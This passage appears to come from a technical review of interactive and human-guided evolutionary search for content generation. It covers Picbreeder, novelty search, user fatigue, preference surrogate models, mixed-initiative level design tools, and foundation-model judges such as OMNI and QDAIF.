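The experiment doesn't show that human selection caused the orderly structure. The networks also differ in that NEAT grew one of them from a small beginning, while gradient descent trained the other at full size toward a fixed picture. Kumar and colleagues themselves say that gradient descent needn't always produce tangled networks and that evolution toward a fixed target can produce them too. (Evolution toward Picbreeder images as fixed targets has mostly failed even to reproduce the pictures.)

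Earle and colleagues' replication provides a third case, a rougher skull that one of their smaller models produced using the same NEAT method with no person involved. Changing the network's weights altered the image fairly smoothly and usually left it looking like a skull, but no weight had a clear meaning, such as opening the mouth. This suggests that growing the network through NEAT accounts for some of the order. Human choices may account for the rest, but the comparison is limited because the skulls are different and the two groups used different rules to decide which weight changes to display.

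Kumar and colleagues worry that large AI models may have the same hidden disorder. Their first example is GPT-3, which in all three trials added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-3 is a very old model, and they concede that such signs become subtler or disappear as models grow. They argue that the disorder could remain underneath. The skull example makes this conceivable but doesn't establish it.

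### Asking the computer for something new

Picbreeder's users could start from thousands of pictures that other people had already bred, but someone working alone has no such collection. Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, used novelty search to provide one on demand.

They returned to the maze from the early novelty search experiments. A user sees 12 robots, each drawn as a trail through the maze, selects the promising ones and chooses one of three commands:

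- **Step** produces a single new generation of offspring, as Picbreeder does.
- **Novelty** breeds from the selected robots in the background until it has found 12 whose final positions are sufficiently unlike those already in the session's archive, then shows them to the user.
- **Optimize** rewards closeness to the goal, which is useful once a robot is nearly there.

Six people who knew evolutionary algorithms each solved two mazes five times. Five people did the same task six times without the Novelty command. The table shows the average number of robots each method tested before one reached the goal.

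| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Person with Novelty command | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Person without it | 12,741 | 24,447 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Reward for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Reward for closeness to the goal | 55,066 | solved in only 4 of 30 runs |

People can see the way through the maze and a program can't, so Woolley and Stanley also ran a search that was given the route. They marked the route with waypoints and rewarded robots for passing them. That search still needed over three times as many tests as people with the Novelty command. The people without that command could see the maze too. Knowing the route isn't enough to predict which robot will have descendants that can follow it. A robot that gets far by spinning in loops may be a worse parent than one that stops earlier after a clean turn.

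The command also reduced the average number of commands people gave per solution on the hard maze from about 1,180 to 32, although the first figure varied enormously between runs. More than half of the 32 were requests for novelty. The whole process took less than seven minutes on average, including the time people spent deciding.

The studio could adopt this division of labor. A designer would select a level, ask for a dozen descendants that are as different as possible, and choose again. The program would still need a suitable behavior descriptor. The trails in the maze let people judge 12 robots almost as quickly as 12 pictures. The maze also had a goal, so users knew when they were finished. An open-ended search has no such end point, so even 32 decisions per discovery could eventually exhaust a small team.

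## Reducing user fatigue with models of the user's preferences

In their Picbreeder replication, Earle and colleagues gave their vision-language models 2,000 sessions of 20 generations with 15 pictures each, or 600,000 pictures per archive. A person who spent one second on each picture would need about 167 hours. If the pictures were game levels that each took five minutes to play, the same search would take 50,000 hours, or roughly 25 years of full-time work.

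*Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveyed about 250 papers on searches in which people judge the candidates, and called fatigue the biggest remaining problem. These searches are usually limited to 10 to 20 generations, which at 15 candidates per generation gives only 150 to 300 judgments. Sounds, films and game levels are more tiring to judge than pictures because users have to compare each one with others they remember.

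### How fatigue shows

According to a University of Illinois patent, *Methods and systems for interactive computing*, users may tire within an hour or two, or sooner. Some stop early and settle for a mediocre result, while others carry on but contradict themselves.

The patent describes a way to detect contradictions in a player's answers. The program draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. If a player prefers level A to B, B to C and then C to A, the arrows form a loop. The program can warn the player, give the answers less weight or delete the oldest answer in the loop.

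But a loop doesn't always mean the player is tired. Kangasrääsiö, Chen and colleagues point out in *Interactive Modeling of Concept Drift and Errors in Relevance Feedback* that people learn during an exploratory search and change what they are looking for. The newest answer is probably the mistake if the player is tired, but the oldest is the one to delete if the player has just understood what is clever about C. Before deleting anything, the studio could ask the same questions again after a break.

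### Sharing the work

Picbreeder divided the work among volunteers. Some games collect judgments while people play. In Galactic Arms Race, players' behavior guided the evolution of their spaceships' weapons. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Collaborative Neuroevolution Overview*, more than 1,000 players evolved 379,081 weapons in two months. Collecting judgments this way takes no extra effort from players, but the game records what they use, and they may keep using a weapon that makes the game worse.

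A designer can also pay for judgments. For *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets* (2013), Lehman and Miikkulainen hired 726 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Each task paid five cents for rating nine pictures from 1 to 5. Five workers rated each generation, so a run of ten generations cost $2.50 in wages. All 2,300 tasks cost $115. At the same rate, five ratings for each of 600,000 pictures would cost about $16,700.

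Lehman and Miikkulainen first tried averaging the ratings, but this favored pictures that most people found acceptable and nobody loved. Suppose two workers give picture A a 5 and the other three give it a 1, while all five give picture B a 3. B has the higher average, 3 to 2.6. They therefore gave each picture offspring in proportion to the number of workers who rated it highest. If the other three workers each have a different favorite, A gets two votes and B gets none. This rule protects unusual pictures but ignores how strongly the other workers dislike them. A game studio that used it to choose levels could breed a cruel level that two people enjoy and three find disgusting.

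Paid workers can also do tasks that volunteers would find dull. In one experiment, they repeatedly arranged the same four images on a page, and a separate group of workers rated the final layouts significantly higher than the first ones. In another, evolution started from pictures that a program had already selected for rare visual features. The final pictures were rated significantly higher than those from runs that started with random networks, so the program had saved the workers some of the dull early stages.

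However, 419 of the 620 people who worked on the picture experiments completed only one task. They could judge the nine pictures in front of them but couldn't see where the search was heading. Someone at the studio would still need to follow whole lines of descent.

### Asking for comparisons instead of scores

Users can rate more easily on a coarse scale than on a fine one. Takagi notes that on a scale with 100 levels, nobody can really tell a 62 from a 63. In his group's tests, a coarser scale significantly reduced fatigue. Simulations suggested that the lost precision would matter only after tens or hundreds of generations, by which time most users would have stopped.

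Comparing two candidates at a time is even less tiring. A knock-out tournament finds a winner among n candidates in n − 1 comparisons, so 15 levels take 14 comparisons. But Takagi warns that only the winner's position is reliable, because the second-best level may meet the best one in the first round and be eliminated.

The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It gives each level a hidden score u and assumes that a person prefers level A to level B with probability

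P(A over B) = exp(u_A) / [exp(u_A) + exp(u_B)].

Only the difference between the scores matters. If both levels start at 0, the model gives each a 0.5 probability of being picked. Suppose the player picks A. A simple learning rule raises the winner's score by 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave that choice, and lowers the loser's by the same amount. The scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the model now gives A a 73% chance of being picked again.

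If A wins again, the scores move by only 0.27, because the model already rated A as more likely to win. If B wins instead, they move by 0.73, and A's chance drops to about 39%. One careless answer can therefore undo a correct one, so a program whose users are likely to get tired should make smaller adjustments.

### Training a surrogate model

These scores apply only to levels someone has compared. A surrogate model predicts a person's judgment of a new level from its features, such as its size or number of enemies. The search can then test many candidates without showing them to anyone.

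Llorà, Sastry and colleagues (2005), in *Combating user fatigue in iGAs*, proposed training a surrogate on partial orderings, in which the user has compared some pairs but not others. The University of Illinois patent sets out a procedure of this kind:

1. The user compares candidates two at a time in a knock-out tournament.
2. The program scores each candidate v by the formula f(v) = δ(v) − φ(v). Here δ is the number of candidates that v has beaten, directly or through a chain of results, and φ is the number that have beaten v in the same way.
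3. The program ranks the candidates by score and trains a model to predict the ranking from their features.
4. A search looks for new candidates that the model rates highly. These enter the next tournament along with some of the old ones.

Suppose eight levels play a tournament. In the first round A beats B, C beats D, E beats F and G beats H. Then A beats C, E beats G, and A beats E in the final. A scores 7 because it leads all the others. E leads three levels and trails one, so it scores 2. B lost only to A and may be the second-best level, but it scores −1. Bringing old levels back in later tournaments gives the program a chance to correct such errors. It also makes loops possible, which can't occur within a single knock-out tournament.

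The university claims that the method can cut the number of evaluations by a factor of three to seven. In the patent's main test, one inexperienced user solved disguised versions of OneMax, a simple problem in which the best answer is a string of ones. The baseline was a theoretical calculation for an ordinary interactive search, not a second group of users. In a more realistic test, people tuned a speech synthesizer, and only two of 15 experiments ended with unresolved contradictions.

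In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues report a tenfold reduction from keeping a large population but showing the user only a few members every few generations. That would still leave 60,000 of the 600,000 pictures to look at, or 5,000 hours of play if they were game levels. In a search that large, the surrogate would have to make most of the decisions, and people could check only a sample.

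### Predicting choices or predicting scores

*Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models* (Hornby and Bongard, 2012) compares a surrogate that predicts which of two designs the user will prefer with one that predicts a score for a single design. Both learn from the same graph of choices and use three small neural networks.

The task was to arrange four connected lines into a square. Each page showed 15 designs. Between pages, an evolutionary search ran for 25 generations with a population of 75 designs, and the surrogate made nearly 1,900 judgments that the user never saw. The table shows how many of 250 runs came within 5% or 1% of a perfect square, and how many rounds of selection the successful runs took on average.

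| Method | Within 5% | Rounds | Within 1% | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | 44% | 63 | 3% | 69 |
| Surrogate that predicts scores | 70% | 43 | 46% | 46 |
| Surrogate that predicts choices | 96% | 23 | 84% | 25 |

The surrogate that predicted choices may have done better because it didn't need invented scores. To score designs for training the other surrogate, the program put every design that had never lost a comparison into the top group, removed those designs and repeated the process with the rest. A mediocre design could reach the top group if it had never been compared with a good one.

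Both surrogates also learned from implied preferences. If a user prefers A to D and D to E, the program infers that the user prefers A to E. In one of the paper's examples, five answers yield nine preferences. This gives the surrogates more to learn from when answers are scarce, but a mistaken answer can produce several false preferences.

The "user" in this experiment was a program with a fixed formula for squareness, so neither fatigue nor changing preferences affected its judgments. Hornby and Bongard note that the surrogate used different features from the simulated user, but both sets were based partly on the lengths of the sides and the angles between them. The surrogate therefore already had much of the information it needed. The studio wouldn't have this advantage, because it doesn't know which features make a level fun.

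Tests with people have been less encouraging. Takagi describes a display that arranged candidates by predicted score, which worked well in simulation but didn't significantly reduce fatigue in people. He suggests two reasons why predictions go wrong. The distance measures treated all features as equally important, although eyebrows affect the impression of a face much more than hair does. People also judge candidates relative to others in the same generation, so the same rating can mean different things in different generations.

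In *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006) tried to predict users' scores for tiny mechanical parts. A system with only four hand-written rules was right 77% of the time, which they equate to a 51% reduction in human effort. Four machine learning methods did well in validation tests but did worse on data from the users, whose scoring habits varied too much. The studio should therefore test a preference model on the people it is meant to represent, and consider training separate models for players with different tastes.

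### Choosing the next question

A program can save the user effort by asking only questions it can learn from. If its model predicts a 99% chance that the user prefers A to B, the user's answer will probably change the model very little. Asking looks more useful when the prediction is 50%, but there are two possible reasons for such a prediction.

Suppose the program has three models of the player. For the first pair of levels, all three predict 50%, so they agree that the player has no clear preference. For the second pair, they predict 90%, 50% and 10%. The average is again 50%, but now the answer will favor one model over another. A common measure of this difference is

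expected information = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the predictions.

With uncertainty measured in bits, the first pair gives 1 − 1 = 0. The second gives 1 − 0.65 = 0.35, so the program should ask about the second pair.

Hornby and Bongard describe an earlier system by Schmidt and Lipson that evolved several user models and used them to choose the next pair to show. Hornby and Bongard's own system shows varied designs that its networks rate highly. The model probably learns less from each question this way, but users see more designs they like. A long series of confusing pairs could tire players, so the studio might mix informative questions with levels that the model predicts the player will enjoy.

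### Models trained on other people's judgments

Some designers avoid the training period by using a model that has already learned from other people. Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, used NIMA, which had learned to judge pictures by training on over 250,000 rated photographs. They searched for images produced by a neural network trained on art.

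In the version guided by people, five participants rated 15 images in each of 25 generations. The system also tested 100 small changes to an image and kept only those that raised its NIMA score, but Hall and Yaman could not confirm that people preferred these changes to random ones. In a separate version, NIMA replaced the participants. Its scores rose over the generations, but Hall and Yaman concluded that human guidance was crucial for producing images that people found more attractive.

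Language models can give contradictory answers too. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested them for circular preferences like the tired player's. A test for these must check more than groups of three items, because when some pairs haven't been compared, four items can form a loop that contains no smaller one. A language model that passes this test is consistent, but its preferences may still differ from the player's.

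### When novelty leaves the training data behind

An open-ended search makes users' preferences harder to predict because it keeps moving away from the artifacts that people have judged. The simplest surrogate models give a new level the score of the most similar old one. The patent objects that such a model can't score a new level higher than the best one already judged, and it recommends models that extend the trend beyond the known examples.

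That works for OneMax, where another 1 is always an improvement, but most preferences have limits. Suppose players have judged levels with up to eight moving platforms and usually prefer the level with more. A Bradley–Terry surrogate might learn to add 0.3 to the score for each platform. It then predicts a 77% chance that players will prefer eight platforms to four, which may be about right. But it also predicts a more than 99.99% chance that they will prefer 40 platforms to eight, so it is more confident about this comparison even though nobody has seen a level with 40.

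The surrogate may also miss a new feature completely. If the search produces the first level that lets players rewrite the rules, the surrogate can score it only on its size, platforms and other familiar features.

**Testing on the newest levels.** The studio can regularly ask players to compare recent levels and check how often the surrogate predicted their choices. It should keep these answers out of the training data until after the test, and report the results separately from those for older levels. A surrogate that is right 85% of the time on old levels and 60% on new ones might still have a good overall average. With 40 comparisons, the 60% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the surrogate might be no better than chance on new levels.

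The test should include levels that the surrogate rejected. Otherwise the studio will find bad levels that the surrogate accepted but never good ones that it rejected. Players should also answer some questions twice. If they agree with their own earlier choices only 80% of the time, the studio can't expect 95% accuracy from a model.

**Comparing several surrogates.** Disagreement between models is an easier warning to get because it doesn't require new answers. The program can measure it for every candidate and send the most disputed ones to a person. But models trained on the same answers and features may share the same mistake. Three models that have all learned to add points for platforms will agree about the level with 40 platforms. The studio should therefore ask a person when the models disagree, without assuming that agreement makes asking unnecessary.

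A person should judge a level when the surrogates' predictions for it differ widely, when it lies far outside the range of levels already judged, or when it contains something the features don't describe. If the surrogates' accuracy on the newest levels falls close to chance, the program should stop using them to select levels and collect new comparisons among those levels.

The studio must also decide how long the surrogate may run between checks. Hornby and Bongard's 25 generations suited a search for a square because the target did not change. For a search that rewards novelty, the studio could start with five generations and allow more only while the surrogate still predicts players' choices on the newest levels.

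## Searching together with a designer

The people who guided robots through Woolley and Stanley's maze could select robots but not alter them. Mixed-initiative tools let a person, such as a level designer, edit an artifact directly while a search keeps offering alternatives to it. If a suggested room is good except for one badly placed wall, the designer can move the wall in a second, whereas breeding the room until a copy loses the wall might take dozens of generations. If the search is a quality-diversity algorithm, the alternatives vary along features that the person can name.

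The designer can also ignore the suggestions and keep drawing, so the tool doesn't tire people with a fixed schedule of questions. But this gives the tool fewer answers to learn from. Once the level is finished, it may also be hard to tell how much of it came from the designer's intentions and how much from the tool's suggestions.

### A session with the Evolutionary Dungeon Designer

The Evolutionary Dungeon Designer is a program for drawing two-dimensional dungeons, room by room and tile by tile. While the designer draws, an algorithm called Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites runs in the background. Alvarez and Font (2020), in *Learning the Designer's Preferences to Drive Evolution*, outline how the two work together. A session might go like this:

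1. The designer draws a room, say a hall in which two enemies guard a treasure, and locks the tiles around the treasure so that the search can't change them.
2. The designer picks two feature axes. The options are symmetry, similarity, design patterns (arrangements such as corridors and chambers), linearity and leniency, which is roughly how forgiving the room is. Suppose the designer picks symmetry and similarity.
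3. The search breeds variations and displays the best room in each cell as a grid. It keeps rooms that break the rules in a separate population, as feasible-infeasible search does.
4. The designer carries on drawing. Each edit feeds into the running search, so the suggestions change along with the room.
5. The designer applies a suggestion, which replaces the drawn room. The search continues from there, and the designer can edit the new room or swap one of the axes.

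Swapping axes partly solves the problem of choosing a descriptor in advance. A designer who is happy with a room's symmetry can ask for variety in leniency instead. The locks and axes were partly a response to earlier tests, in which game designers complained that the tool didn't account for their intentions or preserve their work, and that its rooms, though they functioned well, looked ugly.

### Learning from the suggestions a designer applies

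The grid shows variety, but it doesn't show which part of that variety the designer wants. Alvarez and Font tried to infer this from the suggestions that designers apply. Each time a designer applies one, their Designer Preference Model assigns a preference of 1 to rooms in the chosen cell, 0.8 to rooms one step away on the grid, and so on down to 0. A small neural network then trains on up to 625 rooms with these labels and helps to score new ones:

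w = min(confidence × test accuracy, 0.5)

score = (1 − w) × original score + w × predicted preference

The published formula repeats the first weight in place of the second, apparently by mistake. Suppose the network's confidence is 0.8 and its test accuracy is 0.5, so its weight, w, is 0.4. A room with an original score of 0.9 and a predicted preference of 0.2 gets a combined score of 0.62. A room with scores of 0.7 and 1 respectively gets 0.82, so it ranks higher. Because w can't exceed 0.5, the network never has more weight than the original score.

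The labels depend heavily on the axes. If the designer replaces similarity with leniency, a room that was next to the chosen one may move to the far end of the grid, and its label then drops from 0.8 to 0 even though the designer's taste hasn't changed. Two rooms that differ by one tile can also get very different labels.

Fifteen game design students tried the tool. They made 105 rooms but applied only 43 suggestions, fewer than three per student, and usually after drawing most of the dungeon by hand. This was too little data for Alvarez and Font to determine whether people come to prefer the network's recommendations. The students also used suggestions as intermediate steps to reshape, so applying a room didn't mean that the student liked it as it was.

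Alvarez and Font concluded that a model that tracks one designer's changing aims will usually lag behind them. They propose building several stable models from the work of groups of similar designers and moving each designer between those models. That would give the tool more data but might pull an unusual designer toward the nearest group.

### Choosing parents on the player's behalf

*Space Engineers* is a video game in which players build spaceships out of blocks. In *Preference-Learning Emitters for Mixed-Initiative Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros (2023) built a tool that displays a grid of ships and breeds new ones from the cell a player selects. One selection yields few new ships, so the tool then runs several generations automatically. A rule called an emitter selects the parent cells for those generations.

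A preference-learning emitter treats the player's past selections as ratings. It trains a model to predict a preference value L for each occupied cell, including cells the player has never selected, and then draws a cell at random with probability

P(cell i) = exp(Lᵢ/τ) / [exp(L₁/τ) + … + exp(Lₙ/τ)].

The temperature τ controls how closely the emitter follows its predictions. At a temperature of 0.5, three cells valued at 1, 0.5 and 0 have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.1, the first cell's probability is over 99%. The tool lowers the temperature as the session goes on, so it explores early and follows the player's apparent taste more closely later.

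The researchers themselves first judged the emitters. Random parent selection matched their wishes poorly. Always reusing the last selected cell matched them almost perfectly but produced few surprises. A neural network with temperature-based sampling gave a good balance between matching their wishes and producing surprises.

Players didn't notice the benefit. Of the 95 who sent feedback, 52 gave valid responses. Each player used four versions of the tool for six rounds each, in random order and without knowing which was which, then ranked their favorite ships from the four versions. The rankings showed no significant difference (p = 0.764). Ships from the learned emitter came first 11 times, compared with 14 for random selection and 15 for reusing the last cell, though they also came last least often. The ratings differed significantly only for response speed, on which the learned emitter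 did worse than two of the other versions.

Gallotta and colleagues suggest that the ships were too alike for any emitter to stand out, and several players complained about this. Some also found the last few rounds useless. But their conclusion that modeling preferences can greatly improve the user's experience is stronger than the player study supports. The learned emitter may do better in a more varied space, but six selections also give it very little to learn from.

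### A window that moves with the user

*Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2023) presents user-controlled MAP-Elites, which lets a user steer the search without a preference model. The search picks parents only from a small window on the map. The user chooses one of four designs from the window, and the window moves to center on the chosen design. The search then selects 10,000 parents from the new window before it shows the next four designs. Offspring can land anywhere on the map, but they become parents only if the window reaches them.

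The test problem was to lay out an apartment with ten spaces. The map's axes measured how compact the rooms were and how close their corners were to right angles, and the window covered 81 of its 4,096 cells. Twelve programs took the place of human designers. Each used a formula to choose among the four designs, and four of the programs switched formulas after five selections.

After ten selections, the designs in the guided search's archive matched the user's formula better on average than those from an ordinary search. This was true for all 12 users when the four designs came from near the window's corners. The ordinary search filled more of the map in every case. A user who switched to wanting the opposite of its earlier choices had to move the window back across the map. Five selections after the switch, the guided search was doing only about as well as the ordinary one, though it eventually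 did better.

But every formula used the same two measurements as the map's axes, so each user wanted something the window could move toward. A person who cares about morning light in the bedroom couldn't steer the window toward it, because neither axis measures it. Sfikas and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best when tastes match the axes, and they expect real people to find the choices harder and more tiring.

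### Comparing suggestions with random ones

None of these tests shows that an algorithm's suggestions help a designer more than arbitrary ones would. Walton, Rahat and Stovold (2021) reviewed the field in *Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Procedural Level Design Tools using a Triple-Blind Mixed-Method User Study* and found that few researchers had checked this. Most papers on level generators reported no user study, and the studies they found had no control group.

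In one study, 24 people each designed five small dungeon levels. A tool measured 31 properties of the maps each person drew or liked, then used an ordinary genetic algorithm, not MAP-Elites, to search for new maps with similar values. It showed eight at a time. Fourteen participants got these suggestions and ten got randomly generated maps. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was in which group until the analysis was finished.

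People who got the evolved suggestions made 14.8 edits per map they kept, compared with 4.1 in the control group. These figures come from the 19 people whose log files arrived intact. Half of the first group said the tool affected how they designed, compared with a fifth of the control group.

The researchers at first took the extra edits as a sign that the algorithm was doing badly, but after reading the participants' comments they interpreted the edits as engagement. This interpretation is plausible, since people who got evolved maps wrote more about ideas such as rewarding exploration. Still, two of them complained that they had to change the suggestions a lot. When asked how hard the task was, only two of the 14 described the tool as helpful, compared with three of the ten in the control group. The study didn't measure whether the finished levels were better.

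A later pair of studies tested MAP-Elites itself. In *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?*, Walton, Evans and colleagues (2024) put a car design game online. An evolutionary algorithm searches for a two-dimensional car that travels as far as possible in 30 seconds. Players can watch, edit cars with sliders or open four pages of suggestions. Three of the pages show the best cars found at different wheel speeds, wheel sizes or body shapes. The fourth, the control, shows a random selection of all the cars tested so far.

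The researchers recorded 808 sessions, and in half of them the player only watched. The table shows how much farther the best car went than the best first-generation car, and how long sessions lasted.

| What players did | Average improvement | Average session |
|---|---|---|
| Only watched | 124% | 7 minutes |
| Used the editor but no suggestions | 243% | 12 minutes |
| Also used suggestions | 420% | 28 minutes |

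Improvement didn't differ significantly between the last two groups because the results varied so much, even though the gap looks large. Players who opened at least one page of suggestions improved their cars significantly more than other active players, and Walton and colleagues conclude that just viewing suggestions helps. But players chose whether to open those pages, and those who did stayed more than twice as long, so they may have been keener players who would have built better cars anyway.

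Players selected more cars from each MAP-Elites page than from the random page, but they didn't spend significantly more time on any of the MAP-Elites pages. The selection counts may also be misleading, because the pages showed different numbers of distinct cars.

In the second study, 12 engineering students worked in a lab with two pages of suggestions, one from MAP-Elites and one random. The pages were labeled only "Insights 1" and "Insights 2", so the students couldn't tell from the names which was which. Nine of them selected cars from the pages, and all nine took more from MAP-Elites. But when asked which page was better, four students mostly favored MAP-Elites, five favored the random one and three were divided. Three students who favored the random page had selected more cars from the MAP-Elites page.

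The students' comments help explain this. Those who mainly wanted a high score tended to like MAP-Elites, which supplied good cars. Those who explored more also learned from bad cars, which showed them which features to avoid. MAP-Elites keeps only the best car in each cell, so its page contained less of this information. Some students selected nothing but still compared the suggested cars with their own.

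The dungeon and car studies used very different control groups, which may explain why their results seem to clash. The dungeon tool's random maps had not been through any selection. The car game drew its random suggestions from a search that was already improving, so many of them were descendants of successful cars, and some were the player's own designs. Suggestions like these are much harder for MAP-Elites to beat. The studies also measured different things. The dungeon study found more editing, while the spaceship study compared finished products and found no difference.

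MAP-Elites suggestions may still be better than random ones, since a small study can miss a real benefit. But a studio should test an elaborate suggestion system against a random sample of its own archive before paying for it. The studio could also show designers a few of those random levels next to the best ones. The car researchers think a mixture may work best, although they haven't compared it with either kind alone.

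### Redirecting programs as they evolve

A 300-line program is harder to judge than a car, whose fault may be obvious after a few seconds on a hill. In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) built a tool for people who supervise evolutionary searches in which a language model writes the programs. They first interviewed eight engineers and researchers, who saw plenty of scores and code in existing displays but couldn't tell which ideas the programs were using.

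EvoMaestro therefore draws the family tree of programs and attaches a plain-language description to each. It groups programs by the reasoning behind them instead of by their code, and by default it flags any program that scores at least 15% higher than its parent. An assistant can explain the code line by line. The user has four means of intervening:

- **Suggest** tells the language model in words how to change a program.
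- **Merge** combines the ideas of two programs.
- **Ban** stops a program from having further descendants.
- **Pace** lets the search run freely, pause after each generation or make one program at a time.

In a seven-day demonstration, an expert spent about 16 hours on a problem of routing traffic between computers. He noticed that the best programs used at most 20 of their allowed 50 seconds, so he told the model to keep searching until just before the limit. The score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. He also merged the original 44,000-point program with one that used a different method, and the result scored 45,000. The best of more than 200 programs reached 45,800. He wrote no code himself, though he was a co-author of the paper. Nobody ran the search without him for comparison, so it might have made similar gains alone.

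Twelve other people compared EvoMaestro with the web display of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type. Each used both tools for 25 minutes, on different problems and in varied order. They rated EvoMaestro higher on all eight questions that applied to both, including how well they understood the search (6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.65). They also reported less mental workload with EvoMaestro.

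These scores record how well people felt they understood, not how well they actually did. A fluent explanation can increase people's confidence without improving their understanding, and Liang and colleagues warn that the generated explanations may be plausible but wrong. The study also didn't measure whether people's interventions led to better programs. With the older display, participants could only write down what they would have liked to do. The trees in the study had 50 programs, and filtering may not be enough to make a tree of thousands manageable.

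### What the tool should log

For each Suggest command, EvoMaestro drafts a recommendation that the expert can adopt, change or ignore. It also proposes partners for Merge. If its log recorded only that an expert had made 30 suggestions, all 30 might have been the tool's ideas. The studio should therefore save the tool's draft next to the text the designer sent.

Counting selections isn't enough either. The lab students used cars they never selected, and the game design students applied rooms they meant to rebuild. A useful log records everything shown on the screen, in what order and for how long. Time on a page is only a rough guide to attention, and Walton and colleagues recommend eye tracking for future studies.

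A designer might make fifteen edits to develop an idea or to repair a bad suggestion, so the log should record more than the number of edits. If the studio stores the level before and after each edit, along with its full ancestry, it can check whether the search kept the change in later generations. The log should also include locks, bans, changes of axis and all the automatic steps in between.

The log should also contain the designer's reason, written before the results come in. Otherwise, a designer can look at almost any outcome and feel that it was the plan. A one-line note such as "fewer enemies, same layout" is enough to compare with what happened next. Liang and colleagues could reconstruct their expert's week partly because he kept notes on his reasoning as he worked.

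Some tools prompt the person in ways that are easy to overlook. *Baba Is Y'all*, described by Walton and colleagues, sorts user-submitted levels into a MAP-Elites grid and encourages people to design levels for the empty cells. Users who do so are designing a kind of level that the tool suggested. A log should record these prompts, because otherwise the result will look more like the user's own initiative than it was.

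The studio can check for passive acceptance by shuffling the suggestions. If a designer takes the top-left level 27 times out of 30 whatever appears there, the designer is probably not choosing between the levels. The studio can also save the state of the search just before an intervention and run it forward several times each with the designer's instruction, with the tool's own recommendation and with neither. Suppose the designer asked for fewer enemies. If later levels average five enemies with the instruction and nine in both of the other versions, the designer steered the search. If the tool's recommendation also produces an average of five, the designer may have agreed with it for good reasons, but the search would have gone the same way without the designer's input.

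## Filtering the archive with AI judges of interest and value

A surrogate model must be trained on a player's own answers, which are often scarce, but a foundation model can start judging levels immediately. The studio could use the foundation model to judge every level the search produces and add only those it approves to the archive.

### Choosing tasks worth learning

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, used a foundation model to choose training tasks for an agent in a simulated world. An agent that picks tasks at random wastes most of its time on ones that are too easy or too hard. OMNI therefore keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate on each task, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly, and favors tasks with high

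learning progress = |p_recent − p_gradual|.

If the quick average has risen to 30% while the slow one is still at 10%, the progress is 0.2. The full method first adjusts both averages to give more weight to tasks the agent rarely completes. A falling success rate also counts as progress, so the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting.

An agent that chooses tasks by learning progress alone can get stuck on trivial variations. Once it can collect one piece of wood, it can make progress on collecting two, then three. OMNI gives the foundation model a list of tasks the agent already does well and asks which others people would find interesting. It then multiplies the sampling weight of the boring ones by 0.001. If "make a stone pickaxe" is judged interesting and "collect seven wood" boring, and both have a learning progress of 0.2, the agent practices making the pickaxe about a thousand times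 as often.

One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones that were the same tasks with larger quantities, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. Another used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks. The table shows the median, across ten runs, of the number of tasks the agent learned to complete at least 20% of the time.

| How the agent chose tasks | Crafter, interesting or boring | Crafter, interesting only | BabyAI |
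|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| Learning progress and the model's judgment | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The model (GPT-3 in Crafter and GPT-4 in BabyAI) did almost as well as an oracle the researchers had built to label the tasks correctly. But Zhang and colleagues had chosen which tasks counted as boring themselves, and "collect seven wood" is an easy case. The model also handled boring tasks that combined two interesting ones or described the same task in different words. These experiments test whether a model can spot redundancy, which is easier than predicting which of two new ideas people would want to pursue.

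### Writing the tasks as code

OMNI's first experiments chose from a fixed list. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write new tasks as programs, each with its own simulated world and reward. The loop runs like this:

1. The program picks a task from the archive and retrieves the ones most similar to it, including some the agent failed. A language model reads these and proposes a new task in words.
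2. A language model turns the proposal into code. It gets up to five attempts to fix errors.
3. A second judge compares the task with its nearest neighbors in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
4. An agent trains on the task, starting from the skills of an agent that solved a similar one.
5. A separate piece of code checks whether the agent succeeded. Solved tasks enter the archive. The language model modifies failed tasks for another try, and those that remain unsolved enter the archive marked as failures.

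The system uses a second judge because the model that proposes tasks can't read the whole archive at once, and evaluating an idea is often easier for a model than producing a good one. In the run the paper shows in detail, agents solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second judge discarded only one task.

When the researchers removed OMNI-EPIC's requests for interesting tasks and its second judge, the tasks covered significantly less of a map based on their text and code. Removing the archive had a similar effect. The full system also solved more tasks that a foundation model rated as interesting, but this is weaker evidence because OMNI-EPIC had already used a foundation model to choose interesting tasks.

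Faldor and colleagues also asked 50 people to judge whether the agent had completed its task, and their answers matched the program's 72.7% of the time. This figure doesn't measure whether people found the tasks interesting.

### Rating stories for quality and kind

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model as the judge of both quality and diversity in MAP-Elites. In one experiment, the goal is to find varied short stories about a spy and a politician. A language model writes each new story, given examples from the archive. The judge is then asked whether the story is good and on topic, and the probability it assigns to "yes" rather than "no" determines the quality score. Its answer to a second question, such as whether the story is closer to romance or horror, places the story in one of 20 bins.

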